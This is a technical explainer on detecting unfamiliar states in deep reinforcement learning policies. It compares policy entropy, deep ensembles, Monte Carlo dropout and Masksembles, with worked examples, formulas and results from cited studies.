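# Ensemble uncertainty for deep reinforcement learning policies: Masksembles, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout as detectors of unfamiliar states

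## What does it mean for a trained policy to be uncertain about a state?

Ensemble uncertainty methods aim to detect when an agent trained by deep reinforcement learning is in a situation unlike those in its training. The agent chooses its actions with a neural network, which produces an output for any input of the right size. A robot trained to walk on carpet will therefore still get motor commands on ice, with nothing to mark them as guesses. Ensemble methods feed the same input to several versions of the network and measure how much their outputs differ. If they differ widely, the system can call in a person or switch to a simple hand-coded controller. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) suggests both fallbacks.

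### States, actions and PPO

At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent receives a *state*, a description of the situation such as a robot's joint angles and speeds or the last few frames of a video game, and picks an *action*. The environment then returns a number, the *reward*, and the next state. The *policy* is the network that maps a state to a probability distribution over actions. If the actions form a short list, the network outputs one raw number per action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For continuous actions such as motor torques, the network usually outputs the centre of a bell curve for each torque. A *value function*, also a network, estimates how much reward the agent will collect from a state onward if it keeps following its policy, with later rewards counting for less.

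Actor-critic methods train the policy (the actor) and the value function (the critic) together. The critic supplies an expectation, and the *advantage* of an action is the amount by which the outcome beat that expectation. If the critic predicted a future reward of 10 and the agent's action led to 12, the advantage is +2. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from this objective for the policy:

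$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability of the action the agent took in state $s_t$, $\hat{A}_t$ for the estimated advantage, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ for the average over a batch of recorded steps. Increasing $L$ makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

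Proximal policy optimization (PPO) runs the current policy for a while, makes several passes of updates over the collected batch, and then collects a new batch with the updated policy. Several passes over one batch can change the policy too much. PPO therefore uses the ratio between an action's new and old probability instead of the logarithm, and removes the incentive to move that ratio outside a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The objective can also include two other terms. One trains the critic to predict future reward, and the other, the *entropy bonus*, rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions so that it keeps exploring.

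### Familiarity belongs to the policy

An image classifier has a fixed training set, and an unfamiliar image is one unlike anything in it. A reinforcement learning agent generates most of its own training data. Its actions determine which states come next, so the data change whenever the policy does. Which states end up familiar depends on how much of the old data the algorithm keeps.

PPO keeps almost no past steps because it is an *on-policy* algorithm, meaning that it learns only from steps taken by the current policy. *Off-policy* algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) also learn from past steps stored in a replay buffer, including those taken by much older versions of the policy. *Offline* reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset and collects no further data. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this difference to separate it from off-policy methods, which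 often still gather data as they learn.

According to Bykovets and colleagues, which states are familiar to an agent, or *in-distribution*, depends on the data it trains on. An offline agent trains repeatedly on both good and bad trajectories, so it can give consistent estimates even in states that a good policy would avoid. With a large replay buffer, the familiar states include those the current policy visits and many that earlier policies visited. For an on-policy agent, they include only states close to the paths the current policy takes. States from early in training become unfamiliar through *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains only on newer data.

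Two PPO agents trained in the same maze may settle on different routes, one through the north corridor and the other through the south. Even if both explored both corridors early in training, by the end the south corridor is familiar to one agent and may well be *out-of-distribution* (OOD), or unfamiliar, to the other. No single list of "normal" states for the maze would be right for both. *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines familiar states as those that the trained policy visits with substantial frequency in its training task.

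Bykovets and colleagues argue for the forgetting step but do not measure it. A parking experiment by Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, comes closer to a direct test. They trained agents on four parking tasks in sequence, for 500,000 steps each. The tasks differed only in the angle of the parking space. PPO's success at the first task, perpendicular parking, dropped drastically after the switch to the second. SAC, whose buffer held one million steps, kept its success until about step 1.25 million, by which time new data had begun to replace the perpendicular-parking steps in the buffer. When Nolle and colleagues drew a task at random for each episode, both algorithms reached about the success rates of agents trained on one task alone. So the networks had enough capacity for all four tasks, and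 the forgetting came from the order of the data.

The researchers also tried a remedy on PPO that penalized changes to the weights that had mattered for earlier tasks. Without the penalty, the average change in performance on earlier tasks by the end of training was −0.904. With the best penalty setting, it was −0.764, which is still a heavy loss.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, with two reservations. Success at parking is an imperfect measure of familiarity, because a policy can fail in a familiar state. Forgetting is also probably more gradual in ordinary PPO training than in the parking lot, because slow drift within one task disrupts a policy less than a sudden change of task.

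### Missing data and plain chance

A policy can be uncertain about a state in two ways. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) attributes *epistemic* uncertainty to limited data and *aleatoric* uncertainty to randomness in the environment. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) gives shortcuts the agent has not explored as an example of a source of epistemic uncertainty, and traps that spring at random as an example of a source of aleatoric uncertainty.

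Epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data, but the randomness of individual outcomes does not. Suppose a trap springs on 30% of visits. The standard error of the agent's estimate of that rate is about 0.046 after 100 visits and about 0.005 after 10,000, and it continues to shrink towards zero. Whether the trap springs on the next visit still has a standard deviation of 0.46, however long the agent trains. The uncertainty about the shortcut is entirely epistemic, because a few walks down it would settle where it leads.

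An alarm for unfamiliar states should go off at the unexplored shortcut but not at the well-known trap, so it should measure epistemic uncertainty. Bykovets and colleagues instead describe detecting unfamiliar states as mostly a matter of aleatoric uncertainty, which departs from the term's usual meaning. They add, however, that their scores do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty and can be read as total uncertainty.

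### Grading a score with AUROC

Each detection method gives every state a score, with higher scores meant to indicate less familiar states. Researchers usually evaluate these scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots, for every possible alarm threshold, the share of unfamiliar states that set off the alarm against the share of familiar states that set it off by mistake. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar state scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half.

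With three states of each kind there are nine pairs, and the calculation fits on a napkin.

| Score | Familiar states | Unfamiliar states | Pairs in which the unfamiliar state scores higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 of 9 | 0.22 |

Score A ranks the unfamiliar state at 0.3 above the familiar states at 0.1 and 0.2 but below the one at 0.4, and it ranks the other two unfamiliar states above all three familiar ones. A score that gave every state the same number would tie all nine pairs and get 0.5, which is also the average result for random numbers.

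Score B does worse than chance because it tends to give familiar states higher scores than unfamiliar ones. It is still informative, since reversing its sign would raise the AUROC to 0.78. But nobody can know to reverse it without a labelled sample of unfamiliar states, and the right direction may change from one task to the next. In the experiments of Bykovets and colleagues, the disagreement of four value networks had an AUROC of 0.17 on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and 0.93 on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. Reversing the sign would have raised the AUROC on Ant to 0.83 but lowered it on Swimmer to 0.07.

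AUROC also doesn't determine which threshold to use. Score A has an AUROC of 0.89 regardless of the threshold. Setting the threshold at 0.45 catches two of the three unfamiliar states with no false alarms, while setting it at 0.25 catches all three but also flags one of the three familiar states.

The choice of familiar states for the comparison can matter even more. Many scores rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong, so a fault introduced a third of the way through will look detectable if the steps after it are compared with the steps before it. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports a detector on a lunar landing simulator whose AUROC was 0.90 under this kind of comparison but 0.54 when the comparison was with the same time steps in fault-free episodes.

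### The spread of a single policy

The uncertainty score that takes the least compute needs no ensemble. A policy already outputs a probability distribution over actions, so one could take a flat distribution as a sign of uncertainty and a peaked one as a sign that the state is familiar. The usual measure of flatness is entropy, which is zero when one action has all the probability and largest when all actions are equally probable.

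Entropy fails as a measure of unfamiliarity in both directions. Suppose an agent runs towards a pillar and can pass it equally well on the left or the right. After a million passes, a good policy may give each side a probability of 0.5 and never run straight ahead, for an entropy of 0.69, even though the state is very familiar. Bykovets and colleagues object to both entropy and the probability of the top action on these grounds, because in reinforcement learning there is often no single correct action, and a low top probability may only mean that two actions are equivalent. The size of the entropy bonus also affects how flat the distributions are, for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

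If the same agent enters a room it has never seen, the network might output logits of 6, 1 and 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007, with an entropy of 0.08. Judged by entropy, the new room looks far more familiar than the pillar. Deng and colleagues attribute this to softmax, which discards the overall size of the logits, so 106, 101 and 101 would give the same probabilities. In their tests on Minigrid, a family of simple grid worlds, neither entropy nor the top probability meaningfully distinguished states in the policy's training task from states outside it, while a score computed from the raw logits did better.

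Policy entropy has a mixed record as a detector of unfamiliar states. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, reasoning that acting well mostly means acting non-randomly, so training should lower the entropy in the states the agent visits. They trained PPO agents on four levels of the platform game CoinRun and treated states from newly generated levels as unfamiliar. Eight of the 40 training runs produced a policy that reached the maximum return. Entropy fell during training, as predicted, but the AUROC for these eight policies ranged from 0.52 to 0.76, with a median of 0.63, which Sedlmeier and colleagues judged unreliable.

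Snapshots of the same policies taken after their first update did better, with a median of 0.74. The researchers guess that the network first learns general features of the game's images and later keeps mainly those that help it score. If so, the training that makes a policy better at its task also makes its entropy a poorer guide to what it has seen. No detector in the study separated the two groups perfectly, probably in part because new levels of the same game must contain many scenes that closely resemble the old ones.

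### Comparing several submodels

A single output distribution does not show whether it results from training or is an accident of the network's weights, but comparing the distributions of several *submodels* can give a hint. Submodels are versions of the policy with different weights or different active parts. If they all learn from the same states, training pulls their outputs together in those states but not in states far from the training data, where the outputs depend on whatever made the submodels different. Their *disagreement*, the spread of their outputs in a given state, should therefore be small in familiar states and larger elsewhere.

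Disagreement between submodels distinguishes the pillar from the strange room. At the pillar, every submodel that has learned the 0.5 and 0.5 split gives the same flat distribution, so disagreement is near zero. In the strange room, one submodel may be nearly certain of turning left and another nearly certain of turning right, so they disagree strongly even though each looks confident. The same comparison works for the critic, using several estimates of future reward instead of several action distributions. Bykovets and colleagues call the two versions *policy uncertainty* and *value uncertainty*.

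Disagreement among submodels is an imperfect sign that a state is unfamiliar. One submodel could learn to pass the pillar on the left and another on the right, so they would disagree even in a state that was well covered in training. Submodels with much in common could also produce the same wrong answer in a state that was absent from training. The submodels therefore need to be similar enough to agree in familiar states and different enough to disagree in unfamiliar ones. Deep ensembles try to achieve this with separate networks, Monte Carlo dropout by switching off random units of a single network, and Masksembles by giving a single network a small fixed set of masks that select which units are active.

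## How do deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Masksembles produce several policies?

All three methods replace one set of weights with several and average the predictions. Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020), in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, write them as a single mixture:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p(y \mid x;\theta_k)$$

In their image classifiers, $x$ is an image and $y$ a label. For a policy, $x$ is the state and $y$ the action. $N$ is the number of submodels, and the methods differ in where the weights $\theta_k$ of submodel $k$ come from:

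- In a deep ensemble, each $\theta_k$ is a separate set of weights with its own training run.
- Monte Carlo (MC) dropout stores one set of weights $\theta$ and uses $\theta_k = b_k \cdot \theta$, where $b_k$ is a mask of zeros and ones that the program draws afresh for every pass.
- Masksembles also uses $\theta_k = b_k \cdot \theta$, but with $N$ masks that stay the same from the start of training onwards.

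A very small policy can show how the three methods differ. It takes a state of two numbers, passes it through a hidden layer of five units, and outputs two logits, one for going left and one for going right. Without bias terms, it has 2 × 5 + 5 × 2 = 20 weights. In a given state, each active hidden unit adds a positive or negative amount to the gap, which is the left logit minus the right logit. The probability of going left is 0.5 when the gap is 0, 0.88 when it is 2, and 0.12 when it is −2.

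### Deep ensembles

The standard method for building a deep ensemble comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Several networks of the same design each start from their own random weights and train independently on the whole dataset, each in its own random order. After training, all of them receive the same input, and the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of their probabilities. The researchers recommend five networks. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), five is still common and larger ensembles bring diminishing returns.

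Older ensemble methods often gave each member its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks usually do better with more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made their ensembles worse, and that random starting weights and random ordering of the data were enough for good results. Their method assumes a fixed dataset, which an on-policy agent doesn't have, so anyone who applies it to PPO must also decide which network collects the data.

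A deep ensemble of four small policies has 80 weights. In a familiar state, training has brought the four policies' logit gaps close together. In an unfamiliar state, the gaps might be 2, −1, 3 and −2, so the policies would choose left with probabilities of 0.88, 0.27, 0.95 and 0.12.

Networks with the same design and training data can differ because the loss of a neural network has many low regions. Training moves the weights downhill on the loss from wherever they start, so networks with different starting weights can end up in different low regions. Such networks can fit the training data about equally well and still give different answers on other inputs.

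Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested this explanation on image classifiers. Networks trained from different starting weights ended up with weight vectors at nearly right angles to each other. The angles alone are weak evidence, because renumbering a network's hidden units changes its weight vector but not its outputs, so the researchers also compared the predicted labels. Networks from different starts disagreed much more often than snapshots from a single training run, which mostly agreed.

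Fort and colleagues also applied dropout to a trained network to make variants of it, and the variants' predictions stayed close to the original's. Because less accurate networks tend to disagree more, they divided the share of inputs on which two networks predicted different labels by the error rate. Even after this correction, training networks from new random starting weights gave a better combination of diversity and accuracy than dropout, and the advantage was larger for harder problems and more powerful networks.

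Different starting weights may not be necessary. Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022), in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, removed the sources of randomness in various combinations and found that one source was often enough to make their submodels diverse. Even the small irregularities of non-deterministic training algorithms were enough. Separate training therefore seems to be the essential condition, because it gives small differences time to grow.

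### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was originally a way to keep a network from overfitting. For every training input, the program draws a random 0 or 1 for each unit and multiplies the unit's output by it. The weights of units that drew a 0 get no update from that input. After training, one normally turns dropout off and multiplies the weights by the probability of keeping a unit, which gives a single fixed network.

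In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving dropout on after training. The same input passes through the network several times, with new random masks each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate. Training doesn't change, so the method works on any network that already uses dropout. Bykovets and colleagues used it in their PPO agents, with four passes per state to match the four masks of their Masksembles agents.

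Suppose the five hidden units of the small policy add +2, −3, +1, +1 and +1 to the logit gap in an unfamiliar state. A pass that drops units 2 and 5 has a gap of 4 and gives left a probability of 0.98. A pass that drops units 1 and 4 has a gap of −1 and gives left a probability of 0.27. The network still has only 20 weights. But if the agent returns to the same state, the next passes will use other masks, so the uncertainty score is partly random.

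Gal and Ghahramani justify Monte Carlo dropout as an approximation to Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over all possible weights, and updates it with the data to get a *posterior*. It then averages the predictions of all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability, instead of using a single set of weights. For a neural network, computing this average exactly would take far too much computation. *Variational inference* replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, adjusted to be as close to the posterior as possible.

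Here the simpler distribution is one set of weights with random units switched off, so sampling from it means drawing a dropout mask. Gal and Ghahramani show that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, in effect minimizes the distance between this distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a standard probabilistic model of functions. On this reading, a network trained with dropout already contains an approximate posterior, and each random pass is one sample from it. For numerical predictions, the total variance is the variance across passes plus a term for noise in the data. That term is the same for every input, so only the variance across passes can mark an input as unfamiliar.

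One demonstration of MC dropout used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. Networks trained on the earlier part of the record had to predict values well beyond it. With dropout turned off, the network predicted an absurd value with no indication of uncertainty. With dropout left on, the same network still predicted an absurd value, but the spread across passes was large, which marked the prediction as unreliable.

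Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt the Bayesian interpretation of dropout when the dropout rate is not tuned to the data, because any sensible approximation to a posterior must depend on the data. They find it more natural to interpret dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights.

MC DropConnect is similar to Monte Carlo dropout but switches off individual weights instead of whole units. *DropConnect Is Effective in Modeling Uncertainty of Bayesian Deep Networks* (Mobiny, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) also derives it as approximate Bayesian inference. *Parameters Estimation for the Cosmic Microwave Background with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) describes passing each input through the network several times, as in Monte Carlo dropout.

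### Masksembles

Durasov and colleagues argue that dropout's submodels are similar because the masks change constantly during training. Each unit has to work with every possible combination of other units, which pushes all the submodels towards the same predictions. With a few fixed masks, a unit only has to work with the units that share a mask with it.

The procedure for generating the masks has three settings: the number of masks $N$, the number of ones in each mask $M$, and the scale $S$.

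1. Make $N$ lists of zeros, each with $M \times S$ positions.
2. In each list, choose $M$ positions at random and change them to ones.
3. Delete every position that is zero in all $N$ lists, since no submodel would use the unit there.

A given position is zero in one mask with probability $1 - 1/S$, and in all of them with probability $(1 - 1/S)^N$. The expected width of the layer after trimming is therefore

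$$M S\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{N}\right]$$

With $N = 4$, $M = 2$ and $S = 3$, each list has six positions and the expected width is 4.8. In Durasov and colleagues' example with these settings, one position goes unused, leaving five units, as many as the small policy has. The four masks keep units {3, 4}, {2, 4}, {1, 5} and {2, 3}. In their other example, $S = 2$ and only three units remain after trimming. There are only three ways to choose two units out of three, so at least two of the four masks must be identical. In layers with hundreds of units, identical masks are very unlikely unless $S$ is close to 1.

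An extra layer directly after the hidden layer multiplies each hidden unit's output by that unit's 0 or 1 in the current mask. During training, the program picks one of the $N$ masks at random for each example. After training, it runs the network on each input once per mask and gets $N$ predictions.

Suppose the five hidden units add 1.5, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5 to the logit gap in a familiar state and, as before, 2, −3, 1, 1 and 1 in the strange state.

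| Active units | Gap in familiar state | Probability of left | Gap in strange state | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.88 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.88 | −3 + 1 = −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 and 5 | 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 | 0.88 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.95 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.88 | −3 + 1 = −2 | 0.12 |

Training has made the four pairs add up to the same gap in the familiar state, but not in the strange state. In the strange state, the mixture gives left a probability of 0.52, about the same as at the pillar in the earlier example, so only the separate predictions distinguish the strange state from the pillar. Because the masks never change, the same state always gets the same four predictions.

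There are two ways to fit the masks into an existing design. One is to keep $M \times S$ equal to the layer's original width, which leaves the network about the same size but makes each submodel narrower than the original network. The other is to keep $M$ at the original width and widen the layer, which gives each submodel the original network's full capacity but makes the whole network larger. Larger values of $S$ reduce the overlap between masks and make Masksembles more like a deep ensemble.

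### What four submodels cost

Durasov and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using four submodels for each method. For the detection test, they used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

| Method | Stored weights | Training time | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1x | 10 min | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| MC dropout | 1x | 12 min | 0.90 | 0.92 |
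| Masksembles | 2.3x | 16 min | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Deep ensemble | 4x | 40 min | 0.92 | 0.94 |

On these figures, Masksembles matched the deep ensemble with a little over half the memory and 40% of the training time. The comparison was fair to dropout, since the researchers searched for its best rate, which was about 0.1. But a single network already reached 0.91, so all four methods lie within 0.03 of each other, and the table gives no margins of error. Masksembles also needed a network 2.3 times the normal size to match the deep ensemble. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the researchers kept Masksembles at the size of a single network. Its accuracy there was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on the overlap, compared with 0.74 for the deep ensemble.

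Masksembles saves much less when the network is in use. Laurent and colleagues counted 0.56 billion multiply-add operations for one pass through a ResNet-18, a common image network. Four submodels took 2.22 billion, whether in a deep ensemble or in Masksembles at single-network size. A mask doesn't reduce the work if the program computes every unit and then multiplies some of them by zero, and Durasov and colleagues leave faster implementations to future work. If the work grows in proportion to the number of weights, four passes through their 2.3x network would take about as many operations as nine passes through a single network, more than twice as many as the deep ensemble.

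Methods that need the same number of operations can differ in running time. Turkoglu, Becker and colleagues (2022) timed 16 submodels of a ResNet-18 on one graphics card in *FiLM-Ensemble*. All three methods needed about 9 billion operations, but Masksembles took 6.6 milliseconds, against about 29 for the deep ensemble and 38 for MC dropout. The Masksembles implementation ran its submodels in parallel, while the others ran one after another. Bykovets and colleagues also credit Masksembles with faster inference than dropout because it produces all its outputs in one forward pass. This advantage probably comes more from the implementation than from the method, since dropout passes can also run in parallel, as Gal and Ghahramani point out.

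### Did the parity with deep ensembles hold up?

Mostly not, at least for Masksembles at the size of a single network. Laurent and colleagues tested it with four submodels on three image collections. These are their AUROC values for detecting unfamiliar images:

| Familiar images | Network | Unfamiliar images | Single network | Masksembles | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | House numbers | 0.897 | 0.895 | 0.913 |
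| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | House numbers | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | House numbers | 0.932 | 0.950 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | House numbers | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | House numbers | 0.779 | 0.819 | 0.808 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | House numbers | 0.642 | 0.600 | 0.679 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Textures | 0.809 | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-O | 0.508 | 0.477 | 0.525 |
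| ImageNet | Larger ResNet-50 | Textures | 0.826 | 0.833 | 0.856 |

Masksembles did worse than the deep ensemble in eight of these nine comparisons and worse than a single network in five. The study has a tenth comparison, the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O, but five of its Masksembles figures are identical to another method's, which looks like a copying error.

Turkoglu and colleagues also tested MC dropout, and Masksembles was not reliably better than it either. On CIFAR-100, with four submodels of a ResNet-18, the deep ensemble classified 81.6% of images correctly, a single network 78.0%, MC dropout 75.5% and Masksembles 72.5%. The order was the same with a larger network. They also trained networks to diagnose glaucoma from images of the retina and tested whether these could detect images from a different collection. A single network had an AUROC of 0.68, and the deep ensemble reached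 0.77 to 0.78, depending on its size. Masksembles stayed between 0.71 and 0.72 at three ensemble sizes, while MC dropout varied from 0.70 to 0.78.

Both studies introduced a competing method and used Masksembles as a baseline, so the researchers had less reason to look for its best settings. Neither study tested the enlarged network that Durasov and colleagues used to match deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, so they neither contradict nor confirm that result. They do suggest that Masksembles can't match the quality of a deep ensemble with a network of ordinary size.

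These results are also only indirect evidence about how much the submodels disagree. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Laurent and colleagues scored each image by the highest probability in the averaged prediction, which can be low even when all the submodels agree. They used a measure of disagreement only on ImageNet, where Masksembles did worse than the deep ensemble in every comparison.

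## How do the number and overlap of masks control diversity?

Two Masksembles settings affect how much the submodels can differ. The scale $S$ determines how many units two submodels share, and the number of masks $N$ determines how many submodels there are to compare.

### The expected overlap of two masks

Each mask has $M$ ones in random places among $M \times S$ positions, so any given position holds a one with probability $1/S$. The program draws the masks independently, so two particular masks both have a one in that position with probability $1/S^2$. Over all the positions, the expected number of shared units is

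$$M S \cdot \frac{1}{S^2} = \frac{M}{S}$$

The two masks have $2M$ ones in total. That count includes the shared units twice, so together the masks use about $2M - M/S$ different units. Durasov and colleagues divide the shared units by the units that either mask uses:

$$\text{IoU} \approx \frac{M/S}{2M - M/S} = \frac{1}{2S-1}$$

$M$ cancels out, and $N$ does not appear because the calculation involves only two masks at a time. Trimming the unused positions does not change the result because neither mask has a one there. The formula is approximate because the average of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of the averages, but it agreed very well with the masks that Durasov and colleagues generated. It is less accurate for tiny masks, such as the small policy's four two-unit masks, whose average overlap is 0.17 while the formula gives 0.20.

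The number of masks affects how many units go unused. At $S = 2$, the share that no mask uses, $(1 - 1/S)^N$, is 1 in 16 for four masks and 1 in 256 for eight. With very many masks, every unit is used by at least one mask, and training hardly ever picks the same mask twice. Durasov and colleagues point out that this limit is Monte Carlo dropout. The matching dropout rate is $1 - 1/S$, the share of units each mask switches off. The only remaining difference is that a mask keeps exactly $M$ units, while dropout decides separately for each unit, so the number kept varies a little.

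The same relation gives the overlap between two dropout passes. The best dropout rate on CIFAR-10 was about 0.1, which corresponds to $S = 1.11$. Two passes at that rate share about 82% of the units that either one uses.

### A layer of 64 units

Suppose a layer has 64 units and four masks, with $M \times S$ fixed at 64. The last column assumes that a second layer of the same kind, with independent masks, directly follows the first.

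| S | Units per submodel | Units two submodels share | Overlap | Units no submodel uses | Share of a submodel's weights between the layers that a given other submodel also uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 42.7 | 28.4 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 0.33 | 4 | 25% |
| 3 | 21.3 | 7.1 | 0.20 | 12.6 | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.14 | 20.3 | 6% |

The last column falls fastest because a submodel uses a weight between the two masked layers only if it uses the units at both ends. Another submodel has a $1/S$ chance of using each of those units, so it has a $1/S^2$ chance of using the same weight. At $S = 2$, each submodel uses 32 × 32 = 1,024 weights between the two layers and shares about 256 of them with any one other submodel. The weights from the input to the first masked layer, and from the last masked layer to the output, have only one masked end, so two submodels share half of those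 they each use.

At $S = 4$, four masks of 16 units each could cover all 64 units without overlap. When the masks are random, each pair shares four units on average, and about 20 units are in no mask.

TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.layers.masksembles*, which is adapted from Durasov and colleagues' code, avoids idle units by making the masks larger. For a layer of 64 units and four masks, it gives each submodel 43, 34, 26 or 23 units at the four scales in the table and searches for masks that together use all 64 units. It rejects layers with fewer than 10 units, so it could not run the five-unit policy. It also rejects scales above 6. The overlap at 6 is 0.09, so the submodels never become completely separate networks.

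Submodels can also be built without any overlap. Laurent and colleagues build their Packed-Ensembles from small independent networks and conclude that these can be as effective in an ensemble as large ones. However, overlap gives each submodel more units. In a 64-unit layer, four separate submodels get 16 units each, while four overlapping ones at $S = 2$ get 32.

### From correlation to disagreement

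Overlap matters because submodels that share most of their units are likely to make the same mistakes. A short calculation shows what this does to an uncertainty score. Imagine repeating the whole training run many times, with new data, new starting weights and new masks, and recording what each submodel outputs in one particular state. Suppose the outputs all have the same mean and the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The sample variance of $N$ outputs equals half the average squared difference between pairs, and for any one pair the expected value of this is

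$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(X_i - X_j)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2\right) = \sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

So the expected sample variance of the submodels is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. If the correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, the submodels show half of the true variance $\sigma^2$. If it is 0.95, they show a twentieth. In an unfamiliar state, the submodels might then all give nearly the same answer even though that answer is almost arbitrary.

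This formula doesn't contain $N$ either. Adding submodels doesn't make them disagree more on average, but it makes the measurement less noisy. If the outputs are normally distributed, the standard deviation of the sample variance is $\sqrt{2/(N-1)}$ times its expected value. That ratio is 141% for two submodels, 82% for four and 53% for eight. With two submodels, the measured spread is often small even when the true spread is large, because the two outputs happen to land close together.

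The effect on detection can be large. If a policy has a single output and its submodels' standard deviation is twice as large in every unfamiliar state as in every familiar one, comparing random draws from the two groups gives an AUROC of 0.70 with two submodels, 0.86 with four and 0.96 with eight. Real policies won't follow these figures closely, because most have several action outputs, and averaging over them already removes some of the noise. Real states also differ in ways that no number of submodels can average out. But the calculation shows how adding submodels could improve detection without making them more diverse.

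### Low overlap does not guarantee low correlation

A low mask overlap does not guarantee a low $\rho$, although the two are related and Durasov and colleagues describe the overlap as a control on the correlation between submodels. Even the members of a deep ensemble, which have no units in common, learn from the same data and can pick up the same errors from it. Submodels in a masked network also share a loss function and every layer that has no mask.

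The unmasked part can be large. In the PPO agents of Bykovets and colleagues, the networks for simulated robots have masks after both hidden layers. The networks for Atari games have three convolutional layers, which extract features from the screen, followed by a fully connected layer. They have masks only after the first convolutional layer and at the fully connected layer. Every submodel therefore uses all the weights between the second and third convolutional layers, whatever the value of $S$. If those layers don't respond to a new kind of enemy on the screen, no submodel will react to it.

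Gillis, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case of this problem in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*. Their submodels share an entire image network and differ only in the final layer, which has 32 versions. They measured the diversity of these versions' weights on a scale from 0, where all the weight vectors point along the same line, to 1, where they are at right angles. Ordinary training gave 0.037, and adding a penalty on similar weights raised this to 0.981.

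The submodels' predictions barely became more diverse. On familiar images, the variance between their predicted probabilities was about 0.00005 with the weight penalty, compared with 0.022 for a deep ensemble, which is more than 400 times as large. The AUROC fell from 0.697 to 0.685 for house numbers and rose from 0.646 to 0.656 for photographs of classes left out of training. A larger network gained slightly more, about 0.025 on both tests.

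Gillis and colleagues had much more success penalizing similar activations instead of similar weights. This raised the variance to 0.0093, much closer to that of the deep ensemble, without reducing accuracy. Masksembles submodels share less of their network than these submodels do, so their outputs should differ more. But the experiment shows that nearly unrelated weights can produce nearly identical predictions, so measuring the submodels' outputs is a better way to judge their diversity than relying on the value of $S$.

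### What lower overlap costs

A higher $S$ requires a larger layer if $M$ stays constant (*fixed capacity*), or smaller submodels if $M \times S$ stays constant (*fixed width*).

Keeping capacity fixed can require many more weights. With four masks, a layer needs 1.9 times its original width at $S = 2$ and 2.7 times at $S = 4$. If two neighbouring layers both widen, the number of weights between them grows with the square of the width, to 3.5 times the original at $S = 2$ and 7.5 times at $S = 4$. A deep ensemble of four networks needs 4 times the original weights. At $S = 4$, about half of the stored weights connect units that no mask combines, so they take up memory without being used unless the implementation omits them.

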